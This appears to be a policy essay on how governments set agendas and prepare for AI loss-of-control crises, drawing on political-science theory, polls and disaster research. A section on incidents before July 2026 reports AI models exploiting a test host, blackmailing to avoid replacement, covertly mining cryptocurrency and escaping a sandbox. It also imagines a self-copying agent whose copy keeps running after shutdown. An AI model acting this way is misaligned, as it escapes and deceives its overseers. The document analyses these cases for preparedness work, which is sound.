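OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Although the release was not a disaster, it met several of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden, most people had never used anything like it, and officials could try it on the same day as everyone else. It also suggested possible future harm, at least to people who considered what the next few versions would be able to do. It did not meet the condition that harm should fall mainly on one place or group.

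Policy entrepreneurs raised the alarm about AI in 2023. In March the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license such models, and two weeks later industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. WiredGov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity* notes that the statement came just as the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was about to discuss international AI regulation with President Biden.

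Legislators responded quickly but passed few laws. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191, of which 14 became law. The main federal result was an executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, and its definition of those models mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception. Two days later Sunak opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments including the United States and China signed a declaration that referred to "unintended issues of control".

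Britain changed course the most. In March 2023 its government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and stressed innovation. By November it had hosted the summit and set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to a perceived crisis and the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. If this is right, belief in a crisis had some of the effect that Birkland's theory attributes to an event. The explanation fits the timing, but Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain, and it's hard to separate that ambition from his alarm about AI.

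ChatGPT also reached other countries, but it didn't have the same effect on their politicians. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found, in preliminary results, that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. The problem was as visible in Sweden as in Britain. The difference seems to have been in the politics stream, since Britain had a prime minister willing to spend time on the subject.

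During the policy window, the United States held a hearing and addressed the issue in official documents, two of the steps on the six-step scale. Britain went further, with a named office and an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute. But the institute's job was to test models and do research. Most of the proposals that were ready in 2023 concerned testing and reporting, and governments adopted those. Advocates had much less to offer on how a government should respond if an agent escaped.

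### What lapsed in 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. He asked a group of academics for advice instead, and in June 2025 they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its recommendations included a system for reporting harmful incidents. California enacted a narrower law in September 2025. Kingdon would probably have called this softening up, because a proposal failed, went back to specialists and returned in a more acceptable form.

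The federal losses were harder to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm about preparing for AI crises, lists other losses: the US AI Safety Institute got a narrower mission, an advisory committee on AI went dormant, and the government dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board in the middle of an investigation. Closing the board mattered for preparedness because the board investigated what had gone wrong in major cyber incidents.

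Other governments also lost interest in new rules. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues for the London think tank Chatham House, describes an EU turning from safety towards "competitiveness" and a new British government that had pledged to regulate AI but concentrated on attracting American investment.

Only the politics stream failed. The problem persisted as AI models became more capable, and there were plenty of proposals, including hundreds of AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024. Trump revoked the order as he had promised in his campaign, not in response to new evidence that AI was safe. He could do so without Congress because it was an executive order. Britain's institute, which had staff and a budget, survived the change of government in July 2024, though ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute.

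The problem stream may be partly to blame, though fading alarm would more naturally lead to neglect than to the deliberate repeal that took place in Washington. The warnings of 2023 were about catastrophe, and when none followed, officials could reasonably have become less worried. Public opinion gave them little reason to stay worried. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages centred on extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and partly because they don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The subject stayed in this weaker position until the events of 2026.

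### Writing proposals before they are needed

A window may be open for weeks, while a serious proposal takes months or years to write and revise until it is acceptable to policymakers, so it is too late to start on one once the problem has attention. Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that successful entrepreneurs therefore frame the problem, have a solution ready, and act when policymakers have both a motive and an opportunity to choose it.

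American crisis legislation gives some support to this view. After the SolarWinds hack in 2020, in which attackers reached government networks through a supplier's software, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. According to gabsherm, the law drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The PATRIOT Act of 2001 likewise drew on surveillance proposals that officials already had. gabsherm notes that the successful proposals in these cases came through relationships inside government, which is discouraging for outside researchers, and recommends that they get to know legislative staff early and keep their proposals short. gabsherm doesn't test whether this works, and three or four famous successes can't show how many ready proposals went unused.

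Chatham House recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" international agreements on AI now, so that they are ready to sign when a crisis makes agreement possible. Negotiators would fix the core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and how countries would check compliance. The rest would be modular, with parts to suit a financial failure, a weapons incident or a loss of control. Where possible, existing bodies would enforce the agreement. Governments could help draft an agreement without committing to sign it, which should make it easier to begin while they still disagree.

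The paper's example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of refrigerant gases, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The United States had led the drafting of a complete amendment years before enough governments were willing to accept it, so they could move relatively quickly once they were. Kigali is a good example of a ready proposal but an odd one for a paper about crises, because no disaster preceded it. HFCs mainly endanger the climate and do little harm to ozone, and the agreement depended on diplomacy and an established treaty. Kigali is therefore more encouraging about preparing without a catastrophe than it needs to be for Chatham House's argument. The comparison is limited, though, because AI has no equivalent treaty to amend.

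Some of the paper's other recommendations concern national governments and are closer to the preparedness agenda. It proposes emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions, such as the power to demand data or temporarily restrict an AI system's operation, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. Governments could connect these triggers to their risk registers. The paper also recommends giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response and the funding to carry it out. A single country could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

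Advocates can prepare explanations as well as plans. People will offer competing accounts of an AI accident within hours, so gabsherm recommends circulating clear definitions of the problem beforehand so that officials already have one in mind. Chatham House suggests joint investigations, so that several governments can announce a cause together, and exercises in which officials practise explaining a crisis. It warns that uncertainty about the origins of COVID-19 fed political division and conspiracy theories. Trippenbach and colleagues' findings suggest that explanations should be concrete. "The agent kept deleting files after its owner told it to stop" is probably more useful to a minister than a general warning about extinction.

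### When the ready proposal does not fit

Anyone who writes a proposal before a focusing event has to guess what the event will be. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) traces the EU's AI Act from the European Commission's proposal in 2021 to a preliminary agreement in December 2023. The proposal classified AI systems largely by their intended use. ChatGPT, which was released between those dates and drew wide attention to AI, had no single intended use. The draft did not cover it, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models late in the process. Having a draft law still put the EU ahead of governments that had none.

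During the 2008 financial crisis, Congress quickly approved a Treasury plan to buy banks' bad assets, and within weeks the Treasury was buying shares in the banks instead. It could change course because the law gave it wide discretion. That flexibility was useful, but a legislature may not want to give an agency equally wide powers over every computer that runs AI.

A proposal may also fail to fit the problem because advocates have an incentive to claim that the latest event proves the need for whatever they were already proposing. After an accident with a small company's AI agent, for example, an advocate might propose licensing for the largest models, which might be a good policy but would not have prevented the accident. If officials notice the mismatch, the advocate loses credibility. Otherwise, the government adopts the measure, the problem seems fixed, and the window closes with no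 plan for the next runaway agent.

Preparedness proposals are somewhat less exposed to this risk than regulatory ones, because much of their content is useful whatever the cause. A list of night-time contacts at each AI company and large data centre would help with a hacked model, a faulty one or one that was copying itself. So would a decision about which official is in charge. The triggers for emergency powers are harder to write. If a government defined its trigger as an AI system refusing a shutdown command, the small firm's agent might not activate it, because the original could stop as ordered while its copy kept running.

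## Why government attention moves in bursts, and what small incidents add

A ready proposal is of little use while officials are focused on something else, which is most of the time. Some people in AI safety hope that each small incident will add to officials' concern until they act. Research on how governments handle information gives this hope some support, but it also suggests that officials may forget one incident before the next, or get used to odd AI behaviour and stop noticing it.

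### Long calm and sudden change

Baumgartner and Jones set out the theory of punctuated equilibrium in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. It holds that a policy usually stays almost the same for years and then changes a great deal in a short time. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* points out that Congress did not create Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, in small steps.

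The calm lasts because the small circle of specialists that normally handles a subject also decides what is relevant to it. The officials who once promoted pesticides, for example, cared about growing more food and disregarded environmental harm without needing to hide it. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that policymakers in Washington get more information than they can attend to, since agencies, lobbyists and researchers all press it on them. When policymakers finally consider a neglected view, years of evidence may already support it, and policy can change abruptly.

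Jones and Baumgartner call this pattern disproportionate information processing. Governments focus on one or two indicators and ignore the others until they no longer can, instead of weighing many indicators together and responding in proportion to the size of each change. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) gives the example of Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. Policymakers had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared. Published evidence that AI agents sometimes ignore instructions could likewise have little effect for years and then matter a great deal after one vivid event.

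### What budgets show

Budgets are a good place to test the theory because every change can be measured. If governments responded in proportion, the yearly changes across many programmes would roughly follow a bell curve, since hundreds of unrelated pressures would mostly cancel out. Jones and Baumgartner plotted inflation-adjusted changes in US federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003 and found a great many tiny changes, few moderate ones, and far more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. In Denmark, the median change across government programmes between 1985 and 1986 was 1.4%, but energy and environment lost more than 20% and the foreign affairs and justice ministries gained 13% (Breunig 2006).

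Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in a set of numbers comes from rare, extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found a kurtosis above 3 for all 32 kinds of political activity they analyzed in the United States, Denmark and Belgium. The table gives some of their American results. L-kurtosis measures the same thing but is less affected by a single outlier.

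| Activity | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, for comparison | 3 | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 12.66 | 0.21 |
| House hearings | 26.89 | 0.33 |
| Laws passed | 21.02 | 0.25 |
| Spending in 62 budget categories | 66.47 | 0.48 |

The order is not perfect, but spending is clearly the most uneven. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to friction, the effort of getting many people to agree, which is greatest for budgets. Hearings on loss of control should therefore come and go more easily than money on the six-step scale of preparedness. A budget for AI emergencies is more likely to appear in one large step after years without funding than to grow steadily from a small start.

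Wars and other shocks contribute to the extreme values but don't fully explain them. A study of French budgets since 1820 found nearly the same pattern after leaving out years of war and occupation, and institutions within one country differ from each other although they face the same events. Friction doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because newspaper coverage is also very uneven, and an editor needs far fewer people's agreement than a finance minister does. Imitation probably plays a part, as journalists and politicians follow one another onto a subject.

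### Adding up small incidents

Jones and Baumgartner tested the friction idea with a computer simulation written by the political scientist James Stimson. In each of a million periods, the program draws a signal at random. If the signal and the backlog of unanswered signals together pass a threshold, the simulated government responds in proportion to the signal. Otherwise it responds only partly or not at all, and the unanswered part joins the backlog. The responses followed a pattern much like that of real budgets, though less extreme.

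Suppose four AI incidents cause 2, 3, 2 and 4 points of concern, and a government acts once the total reaches 10. The numbers are arbitrary. After each incident, the new total is the share of the old total that officials still remember, plus the points from the new incident.

| Incident | Weight | Total if officials forget nothing | Total if they forget half between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
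| Second | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 11 | 6 |

With perfect memory, the government acts after the fourth incident. Most people would credit that incident, although the first three supplied 7 of the 11 points. Baumgartner and colleagues make the same point about earthquakes. Friction holds two plates together while pressure builds for years, and the plates eventually slip without an unusual push.

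If officials forget half of their concern between incidents, it stays below 10 points and nothing happens. A fifth incident would need a weight of 7 to bring it to 10. This sequence reaches 10 only if officials forget no more than about 7% each time. More incidents of the same size would not necessarily help. If officials forget half each time, incidents of weight 4 can never raise their concern above 8 points, because at that level they lose 4 points between incidents and each new incident adds only 4.

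The threshold also depends on what else is happening. Baumgartner and colleagues note that a war or an economic crisis makes it harder to get attention for anything else. This was the situation in 2026. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led American voters' priorities in October. Attention to a related problem lowers the threshold. Officials who already worry about hacking may be more willing to hear about an agent that breaks into computers by itself, though they may then treat it only as a hacking problem.

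### Forgetting, and what slows it

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which the public normally loses interest in a problem. At first, the problem alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it. Then a dramatic event suddenly alarms the public, who are also confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the problem and the rest get bored. Finally, the problem enters a long period in which it gets attention only now and then.

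Downs expected this of problems that harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, intrinsically exciting. Loss of control meets the first two conditions because hardly anyone has suffered from it, and the technology behind it is useful to millions of people and very profitable for some companies. It may come to meet the third as reports of models misbehaving in tests become familiar.

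Downs's final stage is more hopeful than it sounds, because the offices and programmes a government creates during the alarm usually survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still ran anti-poverty programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as an issue. Congress replaced the office in the mid-1970s and abolished its successor in 1981, but some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, continue.

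*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked Downs's account against 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Most policy areas had one clear peak decade. Where the records allowed a comparison, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Housing was an exception, with about 16 changes a decade before and after its peak in the 1940s. The overall result still suggests that a policy area rarely returns to its earlier obscurity once it has its own organisations. This is only indirect evidence about memory, though, because a government can reorganise an office without remembering why it exists.

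For AI, a standing office would raise the share of concern that lasts between incidents, because its staff would have to follow the subject even when nobody else was interested. An incident database would let an official who heard about a fourth case look up the first three and check whether they had the same cause. It would work only if companies reported to it and somebody read it.

Elections, staff turnover and long gaps between incidents weaken a government's institutional memory. So does closing the bodies that investigate incidents, as the US government did with the Cyber Safety Review Board. Memory also suffers when agencies classify similar incidents differently, because nobody then counts them together.

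### Sydney and getting used to it

In the example above, forgetting reduces the accumulated total, but an official who has forgotten the last incident may find the next one just as alarming. Habituation reduces the weight of each new incident, because officials remember the earlier ones and have got used to them. If the first incident weighs 4 and each later one weighs half as much as the one before, the total never reaches 10, even if nobody forgets anything.

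The usual example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, built on an OpenAI model. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users, and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and Sydney became a joke in memes and songs. Some people who worry about AI consider this typical. They expect early failures to look clumsy nearly every time, because systems able to do serious damage will come later. The company patches the problem, nothing terrible follows, and people conclude that the worriers were exaggerating. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and called it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers kept seeing damage to the booster seals, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable.

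The argument is plausible for Sydney, but it doesn't show that people will get used to every kind of AI failure. A rude conversation and an agent breaking out of a test computer have little in common except that both involve AI. People laughed at Sydney partly because it couldn't carry out its threats, and that reason doesn't apply to a system that can.

### The incidents before July 2026

AI companies disclosed several small failures in the two years before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that when the target computer in a hacking exercise failed to start, its o1 model found a badly configured control interface on the host machine and used it to get the answer. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test when an engineer was about to replace it. At the end of 2025 researchers linked to the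 Chinese company Alibaba described an agent that, during training and without being told to, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

The largest disclosure came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Anthropic also reported that an early version, told to try to escape from a sealed test computer and message a researcher, did so and then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws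 was unclear.

On the threshold model, these incidents should have added up. They involved different companies, and the later ones were more serious. But most of them appeared in long technical documents that officials would have had to seek out, and no government body was responsible for keeping a running total. Mythos must have carried more weight, since a company rarely holds back its best product. However, the danger Anthropic stressed was hacking, and much of that concern was about what people might do with the model, not about loss of control. On 9 June the company released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards. In the Jones and Baumgartner simulation, a signal in the opposite direction can make accumulated pressure "blow over". The release may have had some of that effect on anyone who had taken the April restriction as the warning.

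### Whether attention built up

Polls do not show Americans growing more concerned about AI with each incident. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June, just before the July incident, and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the movements since 2023 mean little (Pew Research Center, 2026, detailed results). Concern did not visibly rise after the disclosures of 2024 to 2026, but it also did not show the decline that a strong version of the habituation argument would predict.

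Trends on other survey questions are less steady. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so concern seems to have faded and then revived. YouGov (2025) reported that the share of respondents worried that AI could end the human race rose after March 2025. Our World in Data notes that comparable surveys over long periods are rare, and none of these surveys covers agents escaping control.

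Voters can also worry about AI without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not put AI in their top two. The "don't care" in the title somewhat overstates this, because a person can care about something and still rank the cost of living above it. But a politician who looked at these numbers would see little to gain from an AI emergency plan.

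There are more signs of a build-up in Washington. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing in mid-2025 at which Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country, including the United States, might lose control of its own AI. Senator Bernie Sanders devoted a floor speech to AI on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026). In April, a House subcommittee held a roundtable that turned to existential concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), though members also worried about sexual deepfakes and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. These are examples, not a count, and anyone who searched two years of congressional talk for alarm about AI would find some.

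Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025. That ranked AI fourth among lobbying topics, behind the budget, taxes and health, although the categories are not strictly comparable. Lobbying on data centres was growing even faster than AI lobbying as a whole, and neither the count nor this growth is much evidence of attention to loss of control.

### Whether the public leads Congress

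Congress seems to follow public concern about AI only on economic issues, which limits how much that concern matters. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, based this finding on about 4.9 million public tweets from 2017 to 2019 with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets on AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress tweeted about 22% more than usual on AI in the same week. When congressional tweeting rose by the same measure, public tweeting increased by only about 2%. A second analysis, of effects in later weeks, also showed the public leading Congress. The effect was small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress.

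The increase was 20% when people discussed innovation and the economy, and under 4% when they discussed competition with other countries. For ethics, which included safety in Schiff's scheme, it was 13% and not statistically significant. The ethics result is only weak evidence that the public has no influence on the subject, because members of Congress averaged only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, and a real effect could easily go undetected with so few.

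An outside event could also have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week. People who use the hashtag #AI are not a representative sample of the public, and the data end almost three years before ChatGPT. If the pattern still holds, the public is most likely to move Congress on jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities in March 2026, up from 56% in April 2025. A member of Congress who responded to that worry would probably propose retraining or help for the unemployed, and would have no particular reason to ask who is in charge when an agent won't shut down.

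## Whether disasters lead to better preparedness

If officials forget small AI incidents and voters worry mainly about jobs, it may seem that only a disaster would make governments prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues develop this view most fully in a 2026 Chatham House paper, which argues that binding international rules on AI may become feasible only in a crisis. They think governments already know enough to act but have reasons not to: the United States sees little to gain from limiting its own AI companies, China won't let outsiders inspect its models and training, and many other countries fear losing investment or access to the technology. A crisis could break this deadlock by shortening the time for decisions, weakening those who can block them, and making inaction worse for governments than cooperation.

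Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis, and they claim only that crises tend to produce rules, which may be bad ones. They also write about treaties, which are harder to get than a national emergency plan. Still, their main examples of success, such as the nuclear safety agreements after Chernobyl, come from crises that were followed by reform. Measuring how often disasters lead to better preparedness also requires counting the disasters that changed nothing.

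### What 85 countries did after disasters

In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether countries' progress in reducing disaster risk was related to the floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards they had experienced. Under a 2005 UN agreement, governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk. The researchers compared the change in each country's average rating between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with its disasters in 2007–2011. They measured those disasters by the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses, each relative to the country's own long-term average.

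About three quarters of the countries reported progress and a fifth reported decline, but disasters explained almost none of the difference. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative. Chile and Japan, for example, both had far heavier losses than usual, including Japan's losses from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Chile's rating rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase, while Japan's did not change.

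As a partial exception, preparedness ratings improved more after disasters with unusually high economic losses, though this result depended on which years the researchers used as the baseline.

The ratings are a crude measure. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and tightened its safety rules, but its score reflects neither change. A government that has just handled a disaster badly may also rate itself more harshly, which would hide real improvement. The disaster database includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected at least a hundred, so most of the events were nothing like Chernobyl. The study is good evidence that disasters don't reliably lead to better policy, but it can't show what would follow the first disaster of a new kind.

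*Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022) compared 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 with 673 disasters in the preceding years. Almost half of the measures addressed a type of hazard that had recently struck the region, and only 17% addressed a type that had not. Cities with more frequent disasters took fewer measures against hazards they had not recently experienced. If national governments behave similarly, a run of floods or ordinary cyber attacks would make them less likely to prepare for a runaway AI agent. After an AI disaster, they would probably prepare for another of the same kind.

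### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Even after a disaster, politicians may have little to gain from preparing for the next one. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Increasing relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person won the party about 0.8 percentage points more of the vote. They estimated that nationally, a 1% rise in relief spending, about $122 million, would gain roughly 4,500 votes, or one for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters seemed to reward only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops.

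Preparedness spending was nevertheless very good value. A 1% increase over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, was associated with a 0.105% reduction in damage during the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, or roughly $7 for each dollar spent. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 once they included later years and allowed for interest and depreciation. Given the standard error of the estimate, the saving in one cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13 per dollar spent, and additional projects may well save less than the average one. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

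In Healy and Malhotra's data, relief spending in a county rose with the damage from a disaster, but preparedness spending did not clearly respond. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told them that money moved towards relief partly because criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on poor help for victims. The attacks of September 2001 did lead to a large increase in preparedness spending, but mostly for terrorism. Spending on preparedness for natural hazards fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, and Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans the following year.

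Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first, and prevention still had more support than relief after people read arguments for both. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. They cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short thinks officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention.

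The two studies are compatible, because one measured votes and the other measured opinions. If Gilens and colleagues are right about publicity, a minister could get some credit for an AI emergency plan by talking about it. But they surveyed people about natural disasters and epidemics, which people know are real, so their results provide little evidence about whether voters would pay to prepare for something that has never happened.

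### Real learning and fantasy documents

A government can respond to a disaster with new laws and offices and still be no better prepared for the next one. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland examined this issue in aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes. According to a short summary by the Simons Center (2012), he looked for changes in how people understood the problem, in laws and regulations, and in political alliances. After an AI accident, for example, officials might start to treat a runaway agent as a loss of control rather than a software fault. Legislators might require data centres to answer emergency calls, and insurers might join AI safety groups in asking for a national plan.

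New laws are the easiest of these changes to see, but Birkland does not count a law as learning merely because it follows a disaster. Politicians under pressure to act may pass a measure they had always wanted or one that has little to do with the cause. Learning means that officials change policy because they understand the failure better. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States reorganised much of its emergency management and made FEMA part of the new Department of Homeland Security. The poor response to Katrina suggests that officials had learned something about terrorism but lost some of what they knew about hurricanes.

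Official inquiries can also go wrong. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland warns that people prefer simple explanations and tend to deflect blame from the powerful. After Katrina, some blamed poor residents for choosing to live below sea level. An inquiry into an AI accident could blame a junior employee at the company using an AI agent for giving it too many permissions. That finding might be accurate, but it would not improve anyone else's emergency arrangements.

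The sociologist Lee Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* (1999) uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people about an emergency nobody really knows how to handle. His examples include plans to clean up an enormous oil spill at sea, to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident, and to protect civilians in a nuclear war. The plans were detailed and looked expert, but the planners had almost no relevant experience. Oil companies in Alaska had a spill plan before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service. Birkland extends the idea to inquiry reports written after a disaster, which can list "lessons learned" that nobody has put into practice.

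Plans for autonomous AI threats are especially likely to become fantasy documents, because there is no past disaster to compare them with. A plan might say that the developer will shut down every copy of a runaway model, which assumes that the developer knows where all the copies are. Officials could test this assumption by asking a company to locate every running copy of one model by the end of the day. Without such tests, a bad plan could be worse than none, because ministers would think they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in it.

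### Chatham House's three crises

Chatham House compared the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic to see why some crises lead to lasting reform.

| Crisis | Harm | What helped or hindered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies | Central banks and finance ministries already had expertise and emergency powers | Stricter bank rules, including the Dodd-Frank Act and the Basel III capital standards, and a new Financial Stability Board |
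| WannaCry | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day; about $8 billion in losses | Britain had a new cyber centre with technical credibility, but no international body had responsibility | Britain centralised its response to cyber crises; few international rules followed |
| COVID-19 | Over 7 million recorded deaths, and perhaps 19 to 36 million in all | The World Health Organization (WHO) could not enforce anything, and governments disputed the origin of the virus | A pandemic agreement with important gaps, and no strong system for later crises |

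WannaCry is the closest of the three to a runaway AI agent, because it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. It encrypted files and demanded payment. It exploited a known flaw, so organisations could have protected themselves beforehand. It disrupted about a third of the trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England, and cost the NHS £92 million. Some trusts switched off their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. A security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering an internet address that the program was checking. An AI agent might have no such simple off switch, and might react to attempts to stop it.

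Chatham House attributes the success of the financial reforms to four conditions. The crisis harmed all the major economies, the necessary institutions already existed, people broadly agreed on the cause, and a few bodies had the authority to act quickly. The paper adds that reforms need people who keep working for them after the emergency, so that governments don't reverse them. Some of the financial reforms built preparation into ordinary supervision. For example, regulators now score the largest banks, and any bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements.

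Three cases can't establish which of these conditions matter most. COVID-19 harmed every major power, so shared harm is not enough. Governments must create some of the conditions in advance, so a disaster alone may not lead to better preparedness. Britain, for example, set up its National Cyber Security Centre the year before WannaCry. Without it, a less capable body would have coordinated the response to the same attack.

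### Near misses, disasters and treaties

A review in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, examined when warning shots lead to international agreements and reached similar conclusions. It found that agreement is more likely when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is available. COVID-19 appears in both comparisons, and Chatham House also discusses Chernobyl, so the findings are not fully independent.

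The review's nuclear cases are the most useful, because three accidents in the same industry had very different results. After Chernobyl spread radioactive material across Europe in 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft treaties, and the Soviet Union as a member. Fukushima received the same maximum severity rating in 2011, but led only to a non-binding action plan. So severity alone does not determine how strong the resulting agreement is, even when the same institution is available.

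The Three Mile Island accident changed American preparedness but led to no treaty, because the harm stayed in the United States and the problems it revealed were ones Americans could fix themselves. About 140,000 people left the area, and a presidential commission's report prompted reforms in operator training and emergency planning. The nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants, and that institute became the model for an international association after Chernobyl. The accident released very little radiation, yet it did more for national emergency planning than many deadly disasters have. Reform was easier because a regulator had power over every nuclear plant in the country, and AI has no such regulator.

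The Option Space calls the pandemic agreement that WHO members adopted in 2025 the first binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, while Chatham House stresses that important guidance in it is missing or non-binding. Both reviews consider it weak. It took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States. If a pandemic that killed millions led only to this agreement, a smaller AI disaster with a disputed cause would probably not lead to a strong treaty.

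### Recognising an AI disaster as a warning

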